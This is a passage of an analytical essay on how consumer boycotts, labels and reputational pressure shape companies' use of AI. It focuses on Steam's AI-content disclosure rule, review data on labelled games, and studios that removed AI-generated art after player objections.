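# Consumer and audience backlash as a force on how AI is used and built

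## How customers and audiences can put pressure on companies that use AI

Consumer backlash against artificial intelligence (AI) is public objection by customers or audiences to a company using or building AI, whether or not they stop buying. Much of it concerns generative AI, which produces text, images, sound, video or code from patterns learned in training data. Can customers and audiences govern AI in this way, and if so, which part of it?

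Objectors' three main tools are boycotts, demands for labels and reputational pressure. A boycott is an organised refusal to buy or use a product in order to change what its maker does. An AI label is a notice that a work contains AI-generated material, and a no-AI label is a notice or certificate that people made it without generative AI. Labels matter because human authorship is often a credence quality, meaning that buyers cannot check it even after using the product. A reader may finish a novel without knowing whether a person wrote it, so readers who want to avoid AI-written novels need to be told which ones they are. Reputational pressure is the threat that a company will lose customers, staff, partners, investors or political goodwill because of bad publicity. It can arise without an organiser or a fall in sales.

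Customers and audiences often put pressure on the intermediaries between them and the makers, such as shops, platforms, publishers, distributors and prizes. An intermediary can set rules for many makers at once, as the games shop Steam did with its label for AI-generated content.

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that dissatisfied customers can leave, which he called exit, or stay and complain, which he called voice. When customers leave, the firm loses money, but its managers have to guess why. Customers who complain give the reason, though managers can ignore them if they are confident that those customers will keep paying. Boycotters combine exit and voice by leaving, explaining why, and stating the condition on which they will return.

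Much of the dislike of AI seems to come from people who can complain about it but feel unable to stop using it, which makes them unlikely to join a boycott. In April 2026, the Axios article *AI labs don't seem to care that consumers hate them* cited a Pew survey in which half of Americans were more concerned than excited about the use of AI, and a Gallup survey in which 22% of Generation Z were excited about it. The article also described a 20-year-old student who felt she had to learn to use AI to stay competitive in the job market, even though doing so went against her ethics.

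### Private politics

Campaigners who want a company to change can press it directly instead of asking a legislature to force it. The Stanford economist David Baron called this private politics and set out a theory of it in *Private Politics, Corporate Social Responsibility, and Integrated Strategy* (2001). He traced the activist's influence to the possibility that the public will support the cause. The firm therefore has to respond to what it thinks the public might do, and it may give way before many people have acted.

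*Going Head to Head* (Baron, 2003) illustrated the idea with a Greenpeace campaign from 2000. Greenpeace objected to Coca-Cola's use of hydrofluorocarbons, which contribute to global warming, in its dispensing machines. Rather than lobby the Australian government or the US Congress for a ban, Greenpeace published a poster of Coke's polar bears on a melting ice cap and urged people to paste it on the machines. The poster came out just before an Olympics that Coca-Cola was sponsoring. Coca-Cola promised to eliminate the gases from its refrigeration by the 2004 Games.

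Some companies are much easier to pressure than others. According to Baron, the best targets sell consumer goods that people can easily replace with a rival's, and operate in many countries, so that conduct in one can provoke protest in another. A maker of machine tools is less vulnerable because it sells to other businesses. By the same reasoning, a games studio or a soft-drink brand should be more exposed than an AI developer whose main customers are other companies. Market power also protects a target, according to Yakov Bart, a marketing professor interviewed in *Do boycotts against McDonald's and Starbucks work?* (Mello-Klein, 2023).

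A boycott threat can fail even when customers have other brands to choose from. In 1982 the civil rights leader Jesse Jackson threatened the brewer Anheuser-Busch with a boycott unless it gave black-owned banks, wholesalers and suppliers a 15% share of its business. Beer drinkers could easily have switched brands. But the company was proud of its record of employing minorities and had good relations with black leaders in its home city, and it sent a black vice president to hold press conferences wherever Jackson appeared. Jackson backed down after meeting the company's chairman in September 1983.

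Baron suspected that most boycotts fail and that people remember the ones that worked. But he also compared boycotts to the presidential veto. Presidents veto few bills, yet the threat of a veto shapes many more because Congress drafts with it in mind. Companies likewise adopt policies to avoid becoming targets, and a count of boycotts doesn't include those policies.

### What research on earlier boycotts found

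The fullest evidence comes from Brayden King, a professor of management at Northwestern University. King's *A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism* (2008) examined boycotts reported in major US newspapers between 1990 and 2005 to find which targets made a concession, meaning a change in the direction their critics wanted. Accounts differ on how many did. *Brayden King*, a Scholars Strategy Network profile of the researcher, gives 25% of boycotted firms, while NewsOne's *Some Boycotts Are Effective But Not For the Reason You Think* repeats a business-school summary that gives 53 of 144 firms, or 37%. The safer figure is "at least a quarter" of prominent boycotts, which King used in later work. The rate for all boycotts is probably lower, because the sample included only those that reached a national newspaper.

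Companies conceded more often when the press covered a boycott heavily, especially when their reputations had already declined. According to NewsOne, an earlier fall in sales made no significant difference.

*The Tactical Disruptiveness of Social Movements* (King, 2011) examines how boycotts hurt companies' share prices. It covers 133 boycotts of 189 targets, 177 of which had complete enough records to analyse. King used the 239 days before each boycott to estimate how the target's shares normally moved with the market, then compared that forecast with the actual return on the day of the announcement and the day after. The average target did 0.46% worse than forecast. Nothing about the boycotters, such as the size of their organisation or the presence of a celebrity, had a detectable effect on this initial drop.

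Those features did affect later newspaper coverage. Boycotts by large organisations drew more than ten times as much follow-up coverage as boycotts by informal groups, and a celebrity's endorsement almost quadrupled coverage. Companies near the top of *Fortune* magazine's list of admired firms drew 4.4 times as much as unranked ones. Investors then reacted to the coverage, with each earlier article lowering the share-price return on a new day of reporting by about 0.5 to 0.7 percentage points. In King's model, an average extra day of reporting went with a slight rise in the share price, and the losses came as articles accumulated. Kellogg School's *Boycotts and the bottom line* (2011) oversimplifies this as an average loss of 0.7% per day of coverage.

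A fall in the share price at the start also predicted concession, but the effect became negligible once King accounted for press coverage. The number of articles mattered, regardless of whether they were favourable or hostile to the company.

A boycott can win concessions from a company even when its sales hold up. In 1997, the National Hispanic Media Coalition boycotted Disney over its record of hiring Latino executives, and every newspaper in King's study covered the dispute. Disney's sales stayed robust, but its shares fell 3.48% below their expected level, and it eventually announced that it would promote eight Latinos to top executive posts.

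Boycotts usually have little effect on sales, King said in the Northwestern Institute for Policy Research's *Do Boycotts Work?* (2017). Shoppers buy out of habit, and some who denounce a company still buy from it. Others were never its customers, so animal rights activists who boycott KFC, for example, barely reduce its sales.

There are two reasons for caution in applying these results to AI. First, companies do not receive press coverage at random. Editors may favor grievances that executives also find hard to defend, in which case the grievance itself explains some of the apparent effect of coverage. Second, the data end in 2005, when five newspapers were still a fair measure of national attention. By 2017, King was wondering whether the large number of boycotts had diluted their effect, and thought that some targets might do better to wait.

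### When a company gives way

These findings fit a simple model. A company concedes when the loss it expects from holding out exceeds the cost of conceding:

(N × m × t) + R + S + G > C

- N is the number of customers who leave because of the dispute. It should be a net figure, because a boycott can provoke what Kellogg Insight's *How Much Do Boycotts Affect a Company's Bottom Line?* calls a "buycott", in which supporters of the company buy more.
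- m is the margin per customer per month, that is, what the customer pays minus what it costs to serve them. For someone on a free plan it may be close to zero.
- t is the number of months they stay away.
- R is the cost in reputation beyond those departures, including wary partners and investors and customers who never sign up.
- S is the cost in staff: resignations, refusals to do the work, harder recruitment.
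- G is the cost in regulation and political goodwill. Politicians do keep their distance from boycotted firms. The research described in Corporations and Health Watch's *Blacklisted Businesses* found that they refunded a larger share of such firms' campaign contributions.
- C is the cost of conceding, which includes replacing the disputed work, giving up a saving or a contract, and encouraging the next campaign.

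Managers have to forecast every term, and they may do so badly. Outsiders can seldom estimate even N × m × t, although the boycott of ChatGPT over OpenAI's Pentagon contract allows a rough estimate. King's results suggest that for most targets N × m × t is small and most of the pressure comes from R.

How difficult it is for a company to comply deserves as much attention as the pressure on it. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) analysed 43 disputes in which people made explicit demands of those who build or deploy AI systems. It found that institutions weigh compliance against resistance, and that this calculation can matter more than the visibility of the protest. In 2020 the British government dropped an algorithm that had downgraded nearly 40% of A-level results, within days of nationwide protests. It could do so easily because teachers' own assessments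 were available as a replacement. The operators of São Paulo's metro kept their facial recognition system despite similar opposition, partly because they had already paid for it.

### How far a concession goes

An apology and a new way of testing models are both concessions, but of very different reach. A five-step scale keeps them apart:

1. The company apologises and changes nothing else.
2. It removes one item, such as an image or an advert.
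3. It adopts a policy for its own future work.
4. A platform, an industry or a contract imposes a rule on more than one company.
5. A developer changes how it trains, tests or releases its models.

Some companies respond to criticism by diluting it with good publicity, without admitting that it has any merit. *Keeping up Appearances* (McDonnell and King, 2013) examined 221 boycotts and found that the targeted companies put out more publicity about their good works afterwards, and more still when press attention was heavy.

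Pi and colleagues sort outcomes differently, into four categories. Individual outcomes give the person harmed money or a corrected decision. System outcomes repair or withdraw the AI system. Structural outcomes change policies, laws or services beyond one system. The last category covers disputes with minimal or unresolved results. One dispute can have several kinds of outcome. After Air Canada's chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about a fare, a tribunal made the airline pay compensation, and the airline also updated the chatbot. The classification works better for people harmed by a decision than for audiences, who rarely seek compensation. Its structural category is also very broad, since it includes both a city's ban on police facial recognition and a developer's destruction of training data.

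Neither scheme measures how long a win lasts. Many of the wins in the collection were partial or did not last. For example, San Francisco banned government use of facial recognition in 2019, but in 2024 its voters loosened oversight of police surveillance tools.

The first four steps mostly concern use decisions, which are choices about whether, where and for whom a company uses an AI system. A publisher makes one when it chooses between an AI-generated cover and an illustrator's. A safety decision is a choice about how to train, test, secure, restrict or release an AI system so that it does less harm. A developer makes one when it holds back a model because tests show that it helps people write malicious software. An age limit on a chatbot is both a use decision and a safety decision. Readers can see a cover and object to it, but they cannot see that a developer skipped a test, so they may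 not know there is anything to object to.

A change at the fifth step does not necessarily make anything safer. The clearest change to training practice in Pi and colleagues' collection came from a copyright lawsuit. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, settled it by agreeing to pay at least $1.5 billion and destroy its datasets of pirated books. Public pressure can also stop a measure meant to prevent harm. Apple cancelled a plan to scan users' photos for child abuse images after privacy groups and the public protested. Two campaigns in the collection, a hunger strike against Anthropic and the open letter asking for a pause in giant AI experiments, directly targeted the risks of building the most capable general models, known as frontier development. The researchers recorded at most a symbolic outcome for either. To explain the letter's result, they point out that the harms it warned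 of had not yet happened and that its demand conflicted with the industry's commercial direction.

### Why causes are hard to establish

Customers are seldom the only ones putting pressure on a company. In 1995 Shell planned to sink the Brent Spar, a disused oil storage platform, in the North Sea, and Greenpeace activists occupied it with journalists aboard. In the boycott that followed, sales at German Shell stations fell by 20 to 30%. Worker representatives on Shell Germany's supervisory board had already declared their outrage in May, the mayor of Leipzig had banned Shell fuel from city vehicles, and on 19 June the German economics minister announced that his ministry would join the boycott. Shell abandoned the plan that month. Baron presents this as a boycott that worked, but N, S and G in the model all rose within a few weeks, and nobody can say which of them made Shell change its mind,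 or whether any one would have been enough.

Google's employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract, and Project Nimbus, a cloud contract with the Israeli government. Google gave up Maven but kept Nimbus, which Pi and colleagues attribute largely to terms in the Nimbus contract that prevent the company from withdrawing its services. This suggests that the difficulty of conceding was the deciding factor, though the two contracts also differed in other ways.

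The first thing to check in a single case is the order of events, because an outcry can't have caused a change that the company had already planned. A company that does exactly what a regulator demanded, but less than its customers demanded, was probably responding to the regulator. If rivals that faced no campaign made the same change at the same time, a common cause such as a new law or a fall in costs becomes more likely. Companies' own explanations are weaker evidence, since a firm that has just given in to a regulator has an incentive to say that it listened to its customers.

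## Steam's label for games that contain AI-generated content

Steam is the largest online shop for PC games. Since January 2024 its owner, Valve, has required developers to declare generative AI content in the games they sell there. Valve shows much of each declaration on the game's store page, under the heading "AI Generated Content Disclosure". The label is on the fourth step of the scale of concessions because one intermediary's rule binds thousands of developers. But Valve introduced it as it relaxed its rules on AI content, and the pressure for it came only partly from players.

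### From rejection to disclosure

In 2023 Valve was rejecting games with AI-generated art. One developer posted a rejection letter on Reddit in which Valve objected that the art appeared to rely on other people's copyrighted material, according to GamesIndustry.biz's *Developers say Valve blocks AI games from Steam*. In another letter, which GameFromScratch published, Valve declined a game because it was unclear whether the AI tool used to make the images had sufficient rights to its training data. Valve offered to refund the submission fee.

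Some developers concluded that Valve had banned AI content. According to VGC's *Valve clarifies it ‘doesn’t want to discourage’ games with AI generated content*, Valve replied that it did not want to discourage AI and that its reviews reflected copyright law, "not an added layer of our opinion". Valve also said developers were responsible for making sure they had the rights to what they sold.

Valve changed its policy on games that use AI on 9 January 2024. PC Gamer's *Valve updates its Steam policy on AI* quotes Valve as saying the new policy would let it release the "vast majority" of these games. In return, developers had to describe how they had used AI.

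Two years later Valve narrowed what developers had to describe. On 16 January 2026 Simon Carless, who runs the industry newsletter GameDiscoverCo, pointed out that Valve had rewritten the form. The new version excludes efficiency gains from AI tools built into development software. It covers content that ships with the game and that players "consume", such as artwork, sound, story and translation.

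### What the form asks

Developers fill in Valve's Content Survey before the company reviews their game. The first part produces age ratings, and the second covers violence, sex and other mature content. The third part is about generative AI. It now opens with a yes-or-no question on whether the developer used AI to create content for the game. The question also covers the store page, according to GosuGamers' *Steam revises AI policy while keeping generative content disclosure intact*. Developers who answer yes then describe up to two kinds of content:

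- **Pre-generated content** is anything the developer made with AI before release, such as a background painting or a song. The developer promises that it is neither illegal nor infringing and that the game matches its marketing. Valve reviews it in the same way as human-made content.
- **Live-generated content** is what an AI system produces during play, for example the replies of a character that runs on a language model. Valve can't inspect these replies in advance, so the developer must also describe the guardrails that keep the system from producing illegal content.

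Valve does not accept games that generate adult sexual content live, citing legal and customer risks in its *Content Survey* documentation. Players can report illegal live-generated content through a button in the Steam overlay, the menu that opens on top of a running game.

The biggest change in 2026 was that developers whose only use of AI is a coding assistant no longer have to disclose it. The 2024 wording listed code, alongside art and sound, as content to disclose. Using AI for office work is presumably exempt too, as PC Gamer's *Steam updates AI disclosure form* points out. Developers must still disclose AI-generated marketing images, even if nothing in the game itself came from AI.

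Valve's staff compare developers' answers with the game files and the store page. In November 2026 the company said its reviewers check whether developers have properly disclosed their use of AI, according to The Dispute Index's *Tim Sweeney criticizes Steam's AI disclosure labels for games* (2026). Once Valve has approved a game, its developer cannot change the answers without contacting Steam's support team. The system still depends heavily on developers' honesty, because a reviewer sees a finished picture and not how the developer made it.

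These statements also vary a lot in quality. Zhang analysed 584 of them from games released in 2024 and found everything from a single vague phrase to a detailed account. *Player Perceptions of Generative AI in Games* (Bazzaz and Cooper, 2026), which summarises Zhang's work, adds that Valve enforces no standard for how specific a statement must be.

### Copyright, developers and players

Copyright best explains the 2023 rejections. Valve gave it as the reason to both the developers and the press. *Will indemnification commitments address market demands in AI*, an article by the law firm Wilson Sonsini, links Valve's caution to the copyright lawsuits of the time.

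It explains the 2024 reversal less well, because the courts had not settled the question by then. In a statement quoted in *Valve to Allow AI* (Uzel, 2024), Valve said it had come to understand the risks better and had talked to developers who use AI and to companies that build AI tools. Valve did not mention players in that explanation. The developer's promise not to infringe anyone's rights presumably helped as well, since Valve could cite it in a dispute.

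The public half of the rule has more to do with players. Valve chose to publish the survey answers rather than keep them for its own reviewers. GamingOnLinux's *Valve announces new rules for games with AI content on Steam* (2024) reported that it did so to help customers understand how a game uses AI. PC Gamer's *Of course Steam said 'yes' to generative AI in games* (2024) drew a similar distinction, saying that Valve was leaving it to the law to decide what was acceptable and adding one demand of its own.

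A comparison with the Epic Games Store supports this. Epic also sells PC games, to a similar public and under the same copyright law, but its store showed no comparable notice in November 2025. So neither the law nor public opinion forced stores to label AI content. Valve seems to have anticipated what its customers would want, which fits Baron's point that firms respond to what the public might do. Valve had also heard from artists, and in the survey's documentation it called their concerns about exploitation justified.

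Bazzaz and Cooper attribute the 2026 revision to a backlash against the labels, and cite a public attack by Tim Sweeney, the chief executive of Epic Games. The timing fits, since Sweeney had spoken out two months earlier, but he wanted shops to drop the labels and Valve kept them. The exemption Valve granted solved a practical problem, because AI features had spread into so much ordinary software that a literal reading of the old form could have covered almost every new game.

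Most of the policy deals with decisions about how to use AI. The guardrail requirement comes closer to a safety decision because it makes developers restrict what an AI system can do. But it covers only illegal content, and Valve explains it as a response to legal risk. There is little sign that players' objections to AI art influenced it.

### How many games carry the label

About 1,000 Steam games had the label in April 2024, 7,818 in July 2025 and 10,258 in November 2025, according to Totally Human Media figures cited in *AI as a Democratizing Force in Indie Game Development* (Madanamootoo and Alla, 2026). By December 2026, the company's count on We Love It's *AI Disclosures* page had reached 18,364. Of the games released since the rule began, 24.5% had the label.

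The share of games with the label has grown even faster among new releases. GaugeDB's *Steam games with AI disclosures*, which excludes adult-only games, reports the label on 1.3% of games released in 2023 (whose developers added it later), 20.1% of those from 2025 and 41.0% of those from 2026 so far. In November 2026, 53% of new games (2,790 of 5,253) had the label, according to Output Lag's *Steam released 5,253 games in November* (2026). Bazzaz and Cooper give only 10.3% for 2025, probably because their list of 5,970 labelled games was incomplete.

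These figures count only games whose developers disclose AI use, so the true numbers are probably higher. The share of new games with a label roughly doubled in 2026, even though the narrower rule introduced that January should, if anything, have slowed the growth.

Labelled games most often use AI for two-dimensional images. Totally Human Media found that 66% did so, while 29% used it for marketing material and about 17% each for music and translation. The guardrail requirement applies only to games that generate content live, which numbered 410, or 2.2%.

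The label hasn't kept AI out of games. In *Steam新作の生成AI使用、2026年10月は約半数が開示*, 松本 (2026) reported from Japan that some players now want a filter that hides labelled games. A browser extension already highlights labelled games, according to GamingOnLinux (2026). Valve has said that it will not ban AI-generated games outright and will improve its recommendations instead, according to a headline on 3DM, the Chinese site that published *2026年10月Steam新作AI内容比例升至49.9%* (2026).

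### How players rate labelled games

Steam reviewers mark each game as recommended or not recommended. Bazzaz and Cooper used 508,192 English-language reviews to compare games with the AI label to 5,186 games tagged for procedural generation. Procedural generation is an older technique in which a program builds levels or worlds from rules that designers wrote, and players of some genres expect it. Reviewers recommended the AI-labelled games less often overall, but the gap depended heavily on the type of game.

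| Reviews | Procedural games recommended | AI-labelled games recommended | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 86.3% | 68.4% | 17.9 |
| Paid games | 86.9% | 78.9% | 8.0 |
| Free games | 83.1% | 50.1% | 33.0 |
| Early access (on sale while unfinished) | 85.8% | 77.8% | 8.0 |
| Full releases | 86.8% | 65.7% | 21.1 |
| Reviewer had played at least two hours | 91.0% | 79.5% | 11.5 |
| Action games | 87.8% | 60.3% | 27.5 |
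| Simulation games | 75.4% | 73.8% | 1.6 |

The result for free games may depend on a few popular titles. In Steam's "free to play" genre, labelled games did slightly better than procedural ones.

After Bazzaz and Cooper controlled for price, early access and playing time, the odds that a reviewer would recommend a labelled game were still 0.63 times the odds for a procedural game. That figure appears to describe paid games, because their model has a separate term for free ones. If reviewers would recommend a paid procedural game 87% of the time, they would recommend a comparable labelled game about 81% of the time.

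Reviewers who complain about AI account for very little of the overall gap. Only 4.7% of the reviews of labelled games mention AI, and about half of those recommend the game anyway. Leaving those reviews out would raise the labelled games' recommendation rate from 68.4% to about 69.3%, so about 17 points of the 17.9-point gap would remain. Bazzaz and Cooper suggest that the other reviewers share this attitude but express it less articulately. That is possible, but the remaining gap could also exist because labelled games are simply worse.

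To learn what players object to, three coders read 600 reviews that mention AI. Many reviewers took AI content as evidence that the developer hadn't cared, pointing to extra fingers, robotic voices or translations that nobody had proofread. Some began to doubt everything else in the game once they had spotted one AI-generated picture. Others objected on principle. A few said that they had enjoyed the game but were voting against it so that AI art would not become normal. In Hirschman's terms this is voice, and it has added force because the vote counts towards a score that other shoppers see.

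Some reviewers welcomed AI, especially where it allowed a new kind of play, such as free-form conversation with a character. A few criticised developers for not using it to fix a bad translation. The sample can't show how common these views are, because the researchers deliberately drew 70% of it from negative reviews.

*Association between Player Perception and AI Disclosure on Steam* (Wiesinger, Pirker and Helic, 2026) looked for criticism of AI in the text of negative reviews of 70 labelled and 19 unlabelled games. The rate of AI-related keywords was 22.3% for the labelled games and 17.2% for the others. The difference of about 5 points has a 95% confidence interval from −3 to +13, so it could easily be due to chance. The keywords included "lazy" and "soulless", which players use about all sorts of games.

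Madanamootoo and Alla found a larger gap of 11.9 points, with a median of 85.9% positive reviews for labelled games and 97.8% for unlabelled ones. They say the gap cannot be read as an effect of the label, since all 54 unlabelled games had more than 80% positive reviews and were evidently a selection of well-liked titles. The unlabelled games came from Wiesinger and colleagues' data, so the two studies are not independent. Madanamootoo also has an interest in a favourable picture of AI games, as a co-founder of Gamers Home, which offers an AI tool for planning game production, but the pair's caution about the label's effect is justified.

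### Why these studies cannot isolate the label

Labeled games differ from unlabeled ones in many ways besides the label. Developers with little money or time are more likely to use AI art, and may also test less and write weaker stories. GamesRadar+'s *Steam study of over 53,000 games* reports an analysis in which games using AI accounted for 60 to 90% of the growth in monthly releases, and almost none of them made money. If many of these games were rushed, they would get poor reviews with or without the label.

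Bazzaz and Cooper's comparison with procedural games adds to the problem. Players vote on the procedural tag, so a game needs an audience to enter that group. Developers apply the AI label themselves, even to games that hardly anyone plays. Controlling for price and playing time doesn't remove this difference. Playing time may itself depend on quality, since people stop playing bad games sooner.

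Valve could separate the two with an experiment that hides the label from a random half of visitors to a store page, then compares how many people in each half buy the game and what they write about it. A weaker test would take older games whose developers added a label after release and compare reviews from before and after the change. Madanamootoo and Alla had 71 such games but looked only at their overall ratings.

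Some experiments have tested the effect of believing that AI was involved. In an earlier study, Bazzaz and Cooper had people play short levels of *Super Mario Bros.* and the puzzle game *Sokoban* without knowing who or what had made them. The players could barely tell AI-made levels from human-made ones. Yet players who believed AI had made a level rated it less fun and more frustrating than players who believed a person had made the same level. Comparing ratings of the same level keeps its quality constant, but the players formed their own beliefs about who made it, so some may have blamed AI because they were already frustrated.

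The disclosure penalty is the loss of trust, ratings or sales that follows from saying AI was used, even though the work itself is the same. Schilke and Reimann (2025) tested the effect on trust in thirteen experiments, with people in roles such as supervisor, professor, analyst and creative professional. Bazzaz and Cooper report that those who disclosed using AI for a task earned less trust than those who did not. People were trusted even less when someone else exposed their use of AI.

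This is better evidence for a penalty than anything from Steam's reviews, but it doesn't show how large the penalty is for games. Game buyers can watch a trailer, read reviews and get a refund if they have played for less than two hours. Disclosing AI use may affect trust in a professor's marking quite differently from willingness to spend ten dollars on a puzzle game.

### Tim Sweeney's case against the label

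Sweeney argued in November 2025 that an AI tag makes no sense for game shops because nearly all future games will involve AI in their production. On this view, the label is as arbitrary as a notice of the programming language used. By June 2026, Sweeney was also calling the rule irresponsible. Sweeney describes the label as a "Scarlet Letter of AI" that makes it much harder for developers to succeed (Koselke, 2026, *Epic Games boss calls Steam AI disclosures "really irresponsible of Valve"*).

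The composer Joris de Man replied that players have a right to know. The developer Mike Bithell called the case for less-informed customers "a wild stance". Many people in the industry seem to agree with them. In a March 2026 GamesIndustry.biz survey, 88.4% of workers supported disclosure and nearly half disagreed with Valve's narrower rule, according to *Steam AI Disclosure Linked to Fewer Positive Reviews* (Chen, 2026). Sweeney also runs a competing shop, though that doesn't make his argument wrong.

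Sweeney's two claims are hard to reconcile. If almost every game carries the label, it can hardly single anyone out. And the label can only hurt sales if many players care whether a game contains AI-generated content, which is a reason to tell them. Programming languages are different because few players would decide against a game over the language it was written in.

Sweeney has a stronger case if his complaint is that the label is too crude. The same heading appears on a game with one AI-translated menu and on a game made almost entirely with AI. Developers can explain the difference in the text below the heading, but only some write anything specific, and shoppers may not read it. Tyler Wilde of PC Gamer, who disagreed with Sweeney, conceded that developers faced awkward borderline cases, such as concept art that the public never sees. The 2026 revision dealt with several of these cases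 but did not distinguish light use from heavy use.

### When hiding AI pays

A disclosure penalty gives developers a reason to keep quiet. Suppose that labelling a game costs 10% of its revenue, and that getting caught without a label costs 40%. These numbers are invented, but exposure is the costlier of the two, as it was in Schilke and Reimann's experiments. If R is the revenue when nobody suspects AI, and p is the chance of discovery, then:

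- Labelling brings in 0.9R.
- Hiding brings in (1 − p) × R + p × 0.6R, which equals (1 − 0.4p) × R.

A developer does better by hiding AI use when 1 − 0.4p is greater than 0.9, which means the chance of discovery, p, is below 25%. More generally, hiding is better when p is smaller than the loss from labelling divided by the loss from exposure.

If players who want to discourage AI punish labelled games more severely without also increasing the punishment for concealment, they will drive some developers to hide their use of AI instead of disclosing it. For example, if a label cost 20% of revenue and the penalty for concealment stayed the same, hiding AI use would be more profitable than disclosing it whenever the chance of discovery was below 50%.

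Being able to hide AI use also weakens the incentive to avoid it. With a 10% chance of discovery, hiding costs an average of 4% of revenue. A developer who could replace the AI art with human work for 7% of revenue would do so if the alternative were the 10% cost of labelling, but not if they could hide the AI art at an expected cost of 4%.

The chance of discovery depends on the game. Bazzaz and Cooper found that some reviewers compared the developer's statement with the game's images, and some checked old versions of the store page in an internet archive. When a developer disclosed AI in the music but the characters had too many fingers, players treated the statement as a lie. Popular games have more players checking them this way than obscure ones do. Better image generators will also leave fewer mistakes to find. Valve's own check raises the risk of discovery only if the finished game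 contains some trace of AI, unless Valve's reviewers also ask for working files.

Thousands of developers still label their games. Some may think it is right to do so, or fear that Valve will reject their game if they don't. Others may expect to sell so few copies that the penalty hardly matters to them. Chen reports that games with more than 1,000 reviews are less likely to carry a label. Their developers may be able to afford human artists, or they may have more to lose by admitting that they used AI. The label counts don't show which explanation is correct.

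## Game studios that removed AI-generated art after players objected

Steam's AI label works only if developers disclose that they used AI. In many of the disputes over AI in games since late 2025, players spotted AI-generated images by looking closely at the art, and the studio then replaced them. Sega went further in October 2026 and took a whole game off sale. Players also had many other complaints about the game, so it is hard to tell how much the AI art mattered on its own.

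### Total War: SHOGUN 2 Complete Edition

In 2011 the British studio Creative Assembly released *Total War: SHOGUN 2*, a strategy game set in feudal Japan. On 13 October 2026 the game's publisher, Sega, launched a remaster called the *Complete Edition*. It cost $40, or $10 for owners of the original, according to Gamereactor's *Original Shogun 2 Returns After Complete Edition Problems* (2026). Sega removed the original from Steam at the same time, which cut off modders' access to the Steam Workshop, where players share mods.

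GamesRadar+'s *AI-upscaled Total War* reported on launch day that only 19% of the remaster's first 677 Steam reviews were positive. Players found that it ran worse than the original, kept some of the old bugs and added new ones. They resented paying $10 for it and could no longer buy the version they preferred.

Most complaints about the art concerned AI upscaling, in which a model enlarges an old picture and adds detail the original lacked. In one picture of a mounted warrior, the man's nose and moustache had turned into something like a Stormtrooper's helmet. Some of the new art showed hands with six fingers. Hunt (2026) reported the next day in *Holy vibe-coded slop* that players were also sure the developer had used AI without declaring it. If they were right, the developer broke Valve's disclosure rule.

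On 15 October Sega and Creative Assembly announced that they were temporarily taking the remaster off sale and bringing back the original. Plunkett (2026), in *Sega Pulling That Dogshit Total War Remake Is Just So Embarrassing, Man*, reproduced their statement. The companies agreed that the game had fallen short of players' expectations and their own standards, and promised improvements. They didn't mention AI. People who had already bought the remaster could keep playing it.

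By 17 October the score had fallen to roughly 15% positive, based on more than 4,000 reviews, according to Gamereactor's *Sega pulls Shogun 2 Complete Edition from sale after backlash* (2026). The original had a score of 91%, based on more than 22,000 reviews.

On 23 October, the franchise's vice president, Roger Collum, gave Creative Assembly's account in a message that *Creative Assembly Takes Responsibility for Total War* (Nelva, 2026) printed in full. He said that the remaster, which another company had built, had not gone through Creative Assembly's usual reviews. That company was Mataboo, a Warsaw studio that had been accused of using AI assets in earlier releases, according to Plunkett. Collum wrote that Creative Assembly does not use generative AI to create game assets and demands the same of outside developers. An investigation into the remaster was under way. Collum also asked players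 to stop singling out individual employees.

On 26 October the remaster was still off sale with no return date, and neither company had confirmed that anyone used AI on the art. Sega has not said what the episode cost. It temporarily gave up sales of the remaster, though it could still sell the original at €29.99. Creative Assembly had to assign senior developers to the repairs.

### How much of the anger was about AI

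Nobody seems to have counted what the reviewers complained about, so how much the art mattered is a judgement. Gamereactor singled out the art among the complaints, and Collum probably set out a position on generative AI because players were asking for one. Moyse (2026) reports in *Creative Assembly Points to 'External' Partner for the Disastrous State* that the artist Roland McDonald, who worked on the original, was also disappointed by the upscaling. But the companies' first statement was about quality in general, and bringing back the original addressed a complaint unrelated to AI.

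AI is also unlikely to be the main cause because the remaster scored so far below the original, by about 76 percentage points. In Bazzaz and Cooper's study of Steam reviews, 68% of the reviews of AI-labelled games were positive, so AI content does not normally lower a game's score that much, at least when the developer declares it.

*Crimson Desert* is a closer comparison because its developer had not declared its AI art either. The South Korean studio Pearl Abyss released this role-playing game in March 2026, and players soon found paintings with odd limbs and blurry details. The game still sold over 3 million copies in five days, according to Thred's *Crimson Desert developers apologise for using AI art*. Pearl Abyss replaced the paintings in an update just over a week after launch (Push Square, 2026) and did not have to withdraw the game.

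Sega could have patched its pictures in the same way if they had been the only problem. It more likely withdrew the remaster because of the bugs and poor performance, and because it had taken away a version that people liked better. The AI art still added to the pressure, because a distorted face is easy to show in a screenshot, while a performance problem is harder to show to someone who doesn't play. Complaints about AI and complaints about quality also overlap, since a six-fingered samurai offends both people who oppose AI on principle and people who expected competent work for $40.

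### Placeholders and demos

Pearl Abyss said it had made the paintings in *Crimson Desert* with experimental AI tools early in development, to explore tone and atmosphere, and had always meant to replace them, according to ScreenHub's *Crimson Desert dev launches audit after players discover GenAI artwork in game*. Ubisoft had given a similar explanation in November 2025, when players noticed strangely drawn people in an image in the city-building game *Anno 117: Pax Romana*. WN Hub's *Ubisoft acknowledges that an AI-generated image "slipped through our review process"* (2025) reports that Ubisoft issued a corrected version and said the image had got past its reviewers.

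These explanations are plausible, since temporary art is normal in game development and people do forget to remove it. But a studio that offers them is committing only to better checking, and can keep using AI for early drafts as long as none reach the public. PC Gamer's *Ubisoft touches up AI art placeholder that slipped into Anno 117* quotes an *Anno* fan who said that if Ubisoft was going to use cheap tools, they would wait to buy the game until it was cheap.

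Panache Digital Games, the studio of *Assassin's Creed* creator Patrice Désilets, made a much broader promise after players found AI-generated material in the demo of its next game, *1666: Amsterdam*, in June 2026. On 10 June Panache apologised for what it called an oversight and said the full game would contain no AI-generated assets (Gerblick, 2026, *1666 Amsterdam dev apologizes for AI in prologue demo*). In late August, when the game was on sale in early access, Désilets told GamesRadar+ that the team had used AI mostly in conception and pre-production, had removed it all and would not use any again (*After AI backlash, Assassin's Creed creator says 1666*).

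The demo probably helped the players because Panache had not yet sold any copies of the game, so all of its launch sales were at risk, and it could still replace assets as part of normal production. Outsiders can check the finished art for leftover AI-generated images, but they cannot tell whether anyone at Panache uses AI for early ideas.

### Clair Obscur, Divinity and Big Walk

Prize juries, like players, can penalize a studio for using AI, and some care about uses that no player would ever see.

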